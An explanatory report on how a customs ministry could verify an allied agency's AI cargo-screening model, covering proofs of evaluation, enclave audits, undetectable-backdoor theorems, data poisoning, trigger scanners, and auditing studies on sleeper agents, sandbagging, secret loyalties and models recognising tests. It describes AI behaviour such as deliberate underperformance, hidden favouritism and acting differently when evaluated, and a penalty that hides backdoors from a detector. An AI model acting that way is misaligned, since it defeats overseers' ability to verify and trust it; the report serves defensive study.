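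Nobody has built this system. The researchers think a working prototype is about three years away, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training runs spread over several data centres, although many leading models now depend on the first two. If the company fine-tuned a general model on inspection records, the design would also miss that fine-tuning, which is the stage that matters most to the ministry.

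### What the data did to the model

Even a perfect record of every training step would not show how the data shaped the model's behaviour. Suppose the ministry could read the company's full training data and saw that inspectors had found contraband in 5% of the containers they searched, but in only 1% of those from the ally's own exporters. The ministry still could not tell whether the model's low scores for those exporters are skewed, because the data would look the same whether the exporters were more honest or the inspectors had searched their containers less carefully.

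No one can work out what a model will do by reading its training data. The most direct way to learn what one exporter's records contributed is to train the model again without them and compare the scores. With 1,000 exporters, that would take 1,000 training runs. Records can also matter in combination, and testing every pair of exporters would take another 499,500 runs. Some of the differences between runs would come from random variation in training rather than the missing records. Someone who planted false records to create a backdoor could also have made each one look ordinary.

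The ministry could still use the data to decide what to test. If the records contain 40,000 searches of foreign exporters' containers and only 60 of the ally's own, the ministry should not rely on low scores for the ally's exporters until its own inspectors have opened a random sample of their containers.

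## Proving that a safety evaluation was run on the deployed model

A test result helps the ministry only if the tested model is the one scoring its containers. Suppose the ally reported that the cargo model gave high scores to 92% of test consignments containing contraband. Since then, the company may have updated the weights, and the agency may have added a hidden prompt, switched off a filter or converted the weights to 4 bits. After any of these changes, the 92% would still be accurate, but for a different system from the one that produced the score of 87.

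A provider could also deliberately deploy a different model from the one it evaluated. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) imagine such a case in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, which makes it perform somewhat worse, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning. They call this a "Volkswagen scenario", after the carmaker whose diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road.

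A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best score. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if every test is run honestly. If 27 variants each have a true accuracy of 80% and each takes a 500-question test, the best score will be about 83.6% on average by luck alone.

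### The same commitment in two records

The ministry needs two records that contain the same commitment, C, to the model:

- an evaluation record, which shows that the model behind C took a certain test, under certain grading rules, and got a certain result
- an answer record, which shows that the model behind C received the ministry's shipping record and returned the 87

Each record could be a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation, or a signed statement from someone who recomputed the result. The ministry checks both records and compares the two values of C. If the values match, the model that was tested also produced the 87.

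The commitment C should cover the whole served system, not only the weights, or the agency could add a hidden prompt after the test. The evaluation record also has to fix the questions and grading rules so that the developer can't drop questions the model got wrong. To prevent selective reporting, the evaluator can require the developer to commit to one version before the test and log every run.

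Different kinds of evidence may identify the same model by different values. A FlashProve commitment covers the integer version of the model, while an attestation report may contain a hash of the original file. To link the two, an institute that holds the weights would have to compute both values, sign the pair, and test both versions.

A safety evaluation score may not hold after a model update, so the ministry's agreement should state whether the agency may deploy an update before anyone has tested it.

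### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate both records with zero-knowledge proofs on many types of model. They used zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic conditions, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
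2. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each question, it proves that a model with the weight hash H(W) gives that answer.
4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone can compare the answers with the correct ones and work out the score.
5. If a user later challenges an answer, the developer proves that answer too, and the user checks that the proof contains the same H(W).

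Publishing every answer would help a rival distil the model. The developer can avoid this with a further proof that reveals only the overall score. But a single score can hide a weakness that the separate answers would expose. For example, a face recognition system can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups of people. If the ally offers only the overall score of 92%, the ministry should ask for separate results for the ally's own exporters.

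The table shows what one proof cost for some of the models tested.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older design for processing sequences | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
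| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The time needed to generate a proof depends on the number of operations, so nanoGPT took far longer than the image generator despite having fewer parameters. Checking a proof never took more than three seconds.

Each nanoGPT proof covers one token. Proving nanoGPT's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions one after another would take about 32 days. At FlashProve's batch speed, a single H100 could prove a 400-billion-parameter model's answers to the same number of questions in about 2.6 hours, if each question fits in 1,024 tokens. Proving time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to verifying a multiple-choice test of a large model.

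Many safety tests ask for long answers, which are harder to grade. South and colleagues note that to prove a score on HumanEval, a programming test, the developer would also have to prove that the model's code ran and gave the right output. If another model grades the answers, the developer has to prove that model's computation as well, and if people grade them, the ministry has to trust the graders.

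The developer also has to see the questions, because it runs the model and makes the proofs. It could then train the next version on those questions. An evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret needs a different method.

### Attestable Audits

In the method that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits*, the developer and the auditor each send their secrets to a TEE. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the grading code. The audit then goes as follows:

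1. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a TEE that runs published software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and grading code.
2. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test in an isolated area, and produces one overall result.
3. It signs a record that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the code to the result, and publishes the record in a transparency log.
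4. A TEE that serves users fetches the record from the log. When the developer loads a model, this TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the record, and stops if they differ.
5. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

With this system, the ministry would receive each 87 with evidence that the model behind it had scored 92% on the agreed test.

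The developer can also have a TEE quantise the model before the audit and sign a record linking the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then test the smaller version and serve the full one, treating the test as a good approximation of testing the full model. The ministry shouldn't accept this without evidence that the two versions behave alike on cargo records, because the prototype's results show how far they can differ.

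The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE, on ordinary processors. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with the 16-bit version on a graphics processor.

| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
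| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The two versions also had different input length limits, so quantisation may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. The toxicity rates amount to about 12 and 13 replies in 500, too few to show whether either version is safer.

By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but this matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times once the system runs on graphics processors that support confidential computing.

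They also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so each consumer can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because a single broken TEE could expose both the model and the questions.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside organisations had tested one of its closed models in an enclave (also called a TEE) without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the first such evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the approach with public material, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

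The new pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. According to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, on a machine with Intel TDX.

| Organisation | Its part in the pilot | What the enclave was meant to hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the weights and the code that runs the model | The prompts and the replies |
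| MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Supplied unused prompts from its AILuminate safety test | The weights |
| AVERI, an AI auditing institute | Ran the test with those prompts and graded the replies | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a separate test with its own prompts, on harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |
| Google Cloud | Supplied the machine and its attestation service | The weights, prompts and replies |

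OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that manages the uploads and approvals. An enclave usually protects one customer from the cloud company, but here two customers also needed protection from each other. Reading all the code before uploading anything could expose either side's trade secrets, so OpenMined lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

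The pilot fell short of this design because Gemini's code used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect or check all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The stated computing overhead of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's earlier work, not from a measurement in the pilot. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. The ministry will probably face the same obstacles and may not be able to repeat such an evaluation after every update.

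AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The technical report also does not describe any link between the tested weights and the model behind Google's public API. A customer who sends a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite therefore cannot check that the response comes from the tested version.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which lets users check an attestation before they send a prompt (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). If such a service also attested to the hash of its model, and an evaluator had signed a test result for the same hash, users would have evidence that the model answering them was the one evaluated.

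### What Google's own cloud leaves to trust

The physical attacks described earlier need no help from the chipmaker, and Google controls the building where the server stands. This weakens Trask and colleagues' argument that breaking an enclave's protection would take collusion between the cloud company and the chipmaker. Google was also one of the parties in the test, so it was not a neutral host.

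Google also supplies Confidential Space, the system that runs inside the enclave. Its source code is public, but each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly. Google's services sign and verify the attestation report. An evaluator who suspected Google of running different software would therefore have to rely partly on Google's word. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the code of one of Confidential Space's main programs, but that review cannot show which software ran a year later.

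The pilot still protects the prompts much better than an ordinary API does. Anyone who tests a closed model through its API sends the developer readable prompts, which could accidentally end up in training data. To read the prompts in the pilot, Google would have had to attack its own security product, which would be hard to do by accident and very damaging if it became public.

The ministry may need stronger protection if it wants to test the cargo model on its own seizure records, which show what its inspectors know about smuggling. The allied agency would have physical access to an enclave in its own building, which would leave those records exposed, so the ministry should ask for a more neutral site. The ministry should also verify the attestation independently rather than rely on the host's service.

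### Testing from outside and from inside

An auditor with only API access can change an input and see how the answer changes. The ministry could submit 500 pairs of shipping records that differ only in the exporter's country. If the ally's exporters consistently score 15 points lower, the ministry has found a skew without access to the weights. This also tests the model as customers receive it, with its prompts and filters.

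API tests find only the problems that their questions trigger. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) states that many failures become visible only with access to a model's internals, citing *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). An auditor with that access can record the model's activations, or strengthen an internal signal and see what changes. If an activation pattern appears whenever a record names one of the ally's exporters, the auditor could suppress the pattern and see whether the scores rise. But the model studied this way may lack the prompts and filters in the version customers use, so the ministry needs both kinds of test.

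Some evaluators also want access to the training process. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to let outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that a tendency to pursue hidden aims could appear during training and become undetectable before release. It tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier version, an increase that testing either version alone would not have revealed.

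From 2028, Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits and publish summaries if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. AVERI has defined four levels of assurance for audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* presents these levels as rising with the auditor's access. Before relying on an audit summary, the ministry should ask what access the auditor had.

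An enclave could give an auditor access to a model's internals without releasing the weights. The auditor writes a program that reads the activations, the developer approves it, and the program runs next to the model and releases only the agreed results. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested this on eight graphics processors with GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. Tinfoil, the enclave provider that published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account, supplied the platform.

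They report that confidential computing added 33% to 38% to the running time when the auditor's tools were attached. Most of the increase arose because those tools make the processor send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and an enclave has to encrypt that traffic. In one comparison, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with the tools and confidential computing. Inspecting the model this way therefore took nearly five times as long as running it normally, which is probably acceptable for an occasional audit but not for serving customers.

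The enclave has to limit what leaves it, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 5,000 numbers by a matrix of weights. An auditor who exported the layer's inputs and outputs for 5,000 tokens would usually have enough equations to solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors exports. For the ministry, the program could release one number, such as the average change in score when it suppresses the signal for the exporter's country.

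### What a verified score cannot show

South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular test and then deploy that same model. Every proof would be valid, but the model could still perform badly on everything else. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, although the model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. MLCommons warns that good results on its AILuminate benchmark do not mean a model is safe, and that experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, unlike many real prompts. The benchmark covers hazards such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm, so a model that screens cargo could get a perfect score and still miss every container of weapons.

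The ministry could bring its own test into the enclave, using records of containers its inspectors have already opened. Suppose it has records of 2,000 containers, 100 of which held contraband, and the model gives high scores to 80 of those 100. The model's true detection rate for similar containers is probably between 72% and 88%. But if only ten of the 100 came from the ally's exporters and the model caught eight of them, the true rate for those exporters could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

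Even those ranges hold only for containers like the ones in the test. If inspectors chose containers that looked suspicious, the test provides little evidence about well-disguised shipments. Smugglers will also change their methods, so the ministry should keep adding newly opened containers to the test, including those from its random sample.

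## Hidden behaviour in a correctly identified model

Even if the ministry has a valid proof for every score and a verified result on a well-chosen test, the cargo model could still give low scores to one smuggler's containers. If the company planted a backdoor in the agreed weights, every check on identity and execution will still pass.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar risk for a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but its developer has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. In another version, the developer sells tax evaders a tiny edit that makes the model approve their return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street".

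### What a clean test record rules out

The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of a provider's log: a model that fails on a share p of ordinary inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failure in n random tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows ten wrong scores in a weekly batch of 10,000.

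A backdoor can stay far below any such limit. For example, it might react only to a single eight-character code in the shipper's reference field, where each character is one of 32 symbols. A random code would match with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At 10,000 random codes a week, the ministry would trigger the backdoor about once in two million years, but a smuggler who had bought the code could trigger it every time. The 3/n limit applies only to records drawn the way the tests were drawn, not to records that an adversary writes.

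The limit also assumes that the model treats a test record like a real one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. If all the ministry's test records came from past years, a model could tell tests from real use by the date alone. The ministry should mix its tests into the ordinary Monday batch, with current dates and the usual formatting.

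### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings a buyer has no practical way to find a backdoor, even with methods more sophisticated than random tests. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "inspect" and "release". In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

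A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the person looking for the backdoor can see.

In the black-box version, the detector can submit inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography already depends on this assumption. If it holds, a malicious developer can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who has seen several altered inputs still cannot produce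 a new one.

In the white-box version, the detector also has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version only for two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. For one type of network, these are lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography.

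In the white-box version, the developer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training, which shows that the procedure ran correctly, would not exclude the backdoor unless it also showed that those numbers were genuinely random. The verifier could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

Later papers have extended the white-box result, though not to models like the ally's. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which an already trained model does not have, and studies pre-trained image classifiers instead. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) cover a class of networks with many layers. Their backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability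 distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing which is which. But the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Their backdoor is also narrower, in that it lets the developer find very different inputs that get nearly the same output.

Bogdanov and colleagues add that one of the 2022 white-box constructions is weaker than it appears, because someone without the key can alter inputs at least as effectively as someone with it. For language models, the known white-box proofs rely on a form of code obfuscation that is far too slow to use. Existing proofs therefore leave an institute that holds the ally's weights some hope of finding a backdoor. The black-box theorem applies to the ministry, which can only send records and read scores.

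The damage can still be visible even when the theorem applies. An inspector who opens the smuggler's container by chance will find the weapons. The ministry would then know that the score was wrong, but not whether a backdoor caused it.

### Poisoned training data

The company could be honest and still ship a backdoor if someone else had contaminated its training data. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. They mixed documents into the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

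The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for agents with a backdoor that adds a hidden tool call without changing the visible reply.

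These results do not mean that 250 false inspection records would corrupt the cargo model. Gibberish is simple to teach, the models were small by current standards, and further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But a large shipping firm files thousands of declarations a year, and they may well end up in the training data. The company should not assume that a few hundred bad records will have no effect because there are millions of good ones.

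A poisoner of this kind has less power than the developer in the 2022 theorem. Kaneko (2026) argues for this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and the finished model recognises new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them equally well. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training could not have taught it to the model.

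Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. When it was as hard as a cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. The argument does not cover a developer who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. To help collect these examples, the ministry should keep the complete record whenever inspectors find contraband in a container with a low score. A few dozen such records might reveal a common feature.

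### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who holds the weights can also look for a trigger before anyone has used it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. It gets the model to reproduce text memorised in training, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts to them. The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the method found 36 of 41 planted backdoors without a false alarm.

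Khilar's own method examines the suspect model's weights without running it. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's value with its values in about five clean fine-tunes, because any fine-tuning amplifies some of the same tokens. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

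Khilar then defeated the method by adding a training penalty on the signal it measures. The method failed on every model, while the backdoor kept working perfectly. A dishonest developer can add such a penalty, but someone who only slips false records into the training data cannot.

Larger comparisons give mixed results. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the input found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger itself. Testing candidate strings one at a time identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. An auditor would have to build that list without knowing the trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, before counting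 longer phrases.

Some of their backdoors had no trigger phrase and made the model write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. The ministry's equivalent would be a model that reacts to an exporter's name, which is already in the record.

Finding something close to the trigger may be easier than finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An auditor who tried those phrases without success could wrongly dismiss a good lead.

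### What auditors found when someone had planted an aim

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a cue, such as the year given in the prompt, and then applied the usual safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour persisted through all of it, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer than it was. Researchers later detected these models with simple classifiers that read their activations, but nobody knows whether such classifiers would work on a model trained to evade them.

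Since then, several teams have planted hidden aims in models and asked others to find them. Of these aims, favouritism is the closest to the ministry's worry. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when these would benefit a particular politician and the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the relevant conversations, and almost never when the politician was someone else.

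In a broader comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to say which.

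| Study | What the auditor could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger, 7-billion-parameter model | Send prompts, without knowing whom the model favours | 0% of attempts revealed the loyalty |
| | Send prompts, knowing whom it favours | 17% with direct questions, 0% with four other techniques |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | Chat with the model | Right in 35.5% of investigations |
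| | Also have it continue many automatically written texts | 58.0% |
| | Also alter its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues, five models | Send prompts and read activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| | Also train the models | 2 of 5 |

Access to a model's internals gave limited help in these exercises. In *AuditBench*, tools that use activations raised the investigating agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of relatively easy models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models that best resisted confessing. Models that the agent had steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent time pursuing these false leads. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might use the tools better. People have done better in at least one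 case. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams found a planted aim in a 2025 exercise.

One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, which resembles favouritism towards an ally's exporters. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read activations helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The technique requires an endpoint that accepts unusual formats, so the ministry would have to ask for one.

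Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 160 hours on the first phase, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. The opposing team had given the innocent models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious. In the second phase, training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance. This training sometimes improved innocent models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

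That result seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, where training failed to remove the behaviour. A likely explanation is that a sandbagging model misbehaves on the test questions, so training on correct answers directly counters the fault. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions correctly, so training on more of them need not change what it does after a trigger. If an institute fine-tuned the cargo model on newly opened containers, it might correct a general weakness but leave the model still responding to a smuggler's code.

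The ministry can start from Lamerton and Roger's result because it can guess whom the model might favour. Its auditors should test the ally's state-owned companies and largest exporters by name. Even with knowledge of whom the model might favour, most attempts in the study found nothing, so a failure to find bias would be weak evidence that there is none.

### Bias that nobody planted

A model can treat people unequally without a trigger and without anyone intending it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can confirm which model they are testing, but that does not establish how the model behaves. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in its comparison.

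Two months later the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the quality of DeepSeek-R1's code varied with political terms in the request. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request had no such terms, and about 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that training it to follow the party's positions might have affected its code as a side effect.

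Both testers are American and were assessing a Chinese competitor, which is a reason for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the tests. But the difference in code quality is easy for others to check. With about 400 requests that include the political term and 400 that don't, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. The hard part is thinking of the term, because a tester who never mentioned Tibet would not see the effect even after a million requests.

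The same holds for the cargo model. Pairs of records that differ only in the exporter's country would miss a skew that depends on a port, a language or a type of company. Each of those factors needs its own pairs, and the ministry's inspectors are probably better than its statisticians at guessing which factors to test.

### Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a way to remove a model's hidden behaviour without having to detect it. The user asks the model about random inputs instead of the input that matters, and works out the answer from the replies.

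Suppose a model's score should equal 2a + 3b, where a and b are the two numbers in a record. The user wants the score for (5, 4), which should be 22, but fears that the model has a backdoor for exactly that record. Instead of submitting (5, 4), the user submits a random record, say (7, 1), and a second one, (3, 7), chosen so that the two average to (5, 4). The model returns 17 and 27, which average to 22, and the backdoor is never triggered. Repeating this with other random pairs protects against the occasional pair that includes a record the model scores incorrectly.

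The method only needs to send queries to the model, so it works even against backdoors that nobody can detect. However, the model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, and the true answers must follow a simple pattern, such as a formula close to linear. Cargo risk follows no such pattern, because no shipping record lies halfway between one for ceramic tiles and one for machine parts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

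Their 2022 paper analysed a cruder defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that sets off the backdoor, and a developer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. The ministry could apply the same idea by rewriting every address and reference number in a standard form before sending a record. That would defeat the trick with "133 E 64th St.", but not a backdoor that reacts to the exporter's name.

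A trusted institute with the weights could also run the scanners, compare the cargo model with its base model as Khilar does, and read the company's fine-tuning data. Reading the data may be the most productive. Lamerton and Roger asked another language model to rate samples of training conversations, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. A dishonest company could withhold the bad data, so the institute would also need evidence that it had seen the complete set. If the institute finds nothing, it should report the methods it tried and not declare the model free of backdoors.

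The remaining defence is to limit the harm a bad answer can cause. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this harm depends on how much authority the surrounding system gives to a model's output. The same backdoor might produce an odd sentence in a chat window but delete files when the model runs as an agent with full access to a computer. A gate outside the model that approves or refuses each action works regardless of what the trigger is or how it got there. The gate has to be separate software or a person, because a list of permissions that the model interprets does not protect against that model.

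For the ministry, such a gate could be a rule that a score may add a container to the inspection list but never remove one. Inspectors would still open every container that the ministry's own rules select because of its contents, its route or an intelligence tip, even if the model scored it at zero. A smuggler with a working trigger could then escape only the extra inspections that the model's score would have added. However, the model could no longer reduce inspectors' current workload, which is often why a ministry buys one.

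## Checking the answers and comparing independent models

For some questions, the ministry can check the answer itself and needs no evidence about the model. Suppose it asks the allied agency's model for next week's inspection rota instead of a risk score. A short program can confirm that the rota covers every container on the list, never puts an inspector in two places at once and leaves time to travel between ports. If the rota passes, the ministry doesn't have to know which model wrote it or whether the contractor altered it on the way.

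### Answers that a program can check

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) defines a program checker as an algorithm that tests an untrusted program's answer to one input. With high probability, the checker accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and rejects it if the answer to this input is wrong. The definition assumes nothing about how the program works, so a checker written for ordinary software works equally well on a language model's answers. A grant summary on Grantome describes checking as a compromise between testing a program, which gives no mathematical guarantee, and proving the program correct, which is hard.

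Checking is worthwhile when it takes much less work than producing the answer. Freivalds' check, described earlier, meets this condition for matrix products. Sorting is a simpler case. One pass through the sorted list confirms the order, and comparing it with the original list confirms that no item has gone missing.

A checker tests only the conditions somebody wrote into it. A valid rota could still be wasteful, or could leave one exporter's containers until late on Friday, when inspectors are in a hurry. Sometimes an extra fact settles whether an answer is the best possible. If every inspection takes at least two hours and the team has 80 hours, a rota that covers 40 containers covers as many as the team can inspect.

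In mathematics and software, a model can supply a formal proof with its answer, and a proof checker such as Lean then tests every step. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) lists several systems that write such proofs, including AlphaGeometry, which proves olympiad-level geometry theorems. The user still has to read the theorem carefully, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

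### Training a model to prove each answer

A model that scores 99% on a test may still be wrong about the question you asked. Amit and colleagues therefore train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then try to convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people write for one kind of question. Like the proof systems described earlier, it must be complete and sound, but here the model must prove that the answer is right, not that a certain model produced it. The symbol s denotes the highest probability with which any prover can get a wrong answer accepted.

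A model's verifiability, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a typical input. The model's answers are then correct with probability at least β − s. Verifiability is an average, like a test score, but soundness holds for every input, including one an adversary chose.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

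84·(−1) + 30·3 = 6

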